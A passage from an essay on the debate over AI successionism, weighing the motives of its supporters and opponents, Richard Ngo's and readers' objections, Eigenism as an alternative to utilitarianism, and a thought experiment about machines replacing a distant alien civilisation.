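Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that it is bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He thought Kulveit could have written much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the ideas of people who expect AI to bring doom. The reader who defended sincere reasoning argued that we can discredit almost any belief, including our own, if we explain it entirely by the comfort it brings and ignore the possibility that people reasoned their way to it.

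### The opponents' motives

Two of Kulveit's arguments against successionism appeal to the same motives that might make an AI heir attractive. One is that most people want their children to inherit the future. The other is that extinction would betray the countless generations who struggled and made sacrifices to get us here. A grandmother who hopes to live on through her family would lose that hope if machines replaced humanity, so she has a personal stake in believing that replacement would be wrong. Her stake has the same weight as evidence as an engineer's hope of living on through his machine.

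One reader of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* wondered whether believing that doom is very likely might be the comfortable belief, because further bad news then hurts less and one's own failures are unlikely to have made the difference. Another cited the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that part of the appeal of expecting disaster is feeling that one has a secret and momentous insight. People who warn about AI can also gain jobs, donations and their friends' respect.

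The critics of utilitarianism in AI Frontiers recommend *Eigenism*, a theory on which we should care about others' wellbeing in proportion to how closely we are connected with them. On this view, parents may put their own children first, and humanity has no duty to make way for happier strangers. A utilitarian could answer that this only presents a bias as a principle. But most people think a mother who loved all children equally would be missing something, and we can't settle the dispute by pointing out that evolution or the fear of death made mothers partial.

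A living child has interests of her own, whatever her parents hope to gain from her, and violent extinction would harm her. An opponent of successionism can therefore object for the child's sake. Nobody yet knows whether an AI has interests, so a successionist who argues for the AI's sake must first show that it does.

We can still ask opponents a version of the question about aliens. Suppose machines that would live better lives were about to replace a human civilisation on a distant planet, one with no ties to ours and no chance of contacting us. Opponents who would object as strongly as they do to replacement on Earth are not just protecting their own descendants. Those who would mind much less probably object partly because they want descendants of their own.
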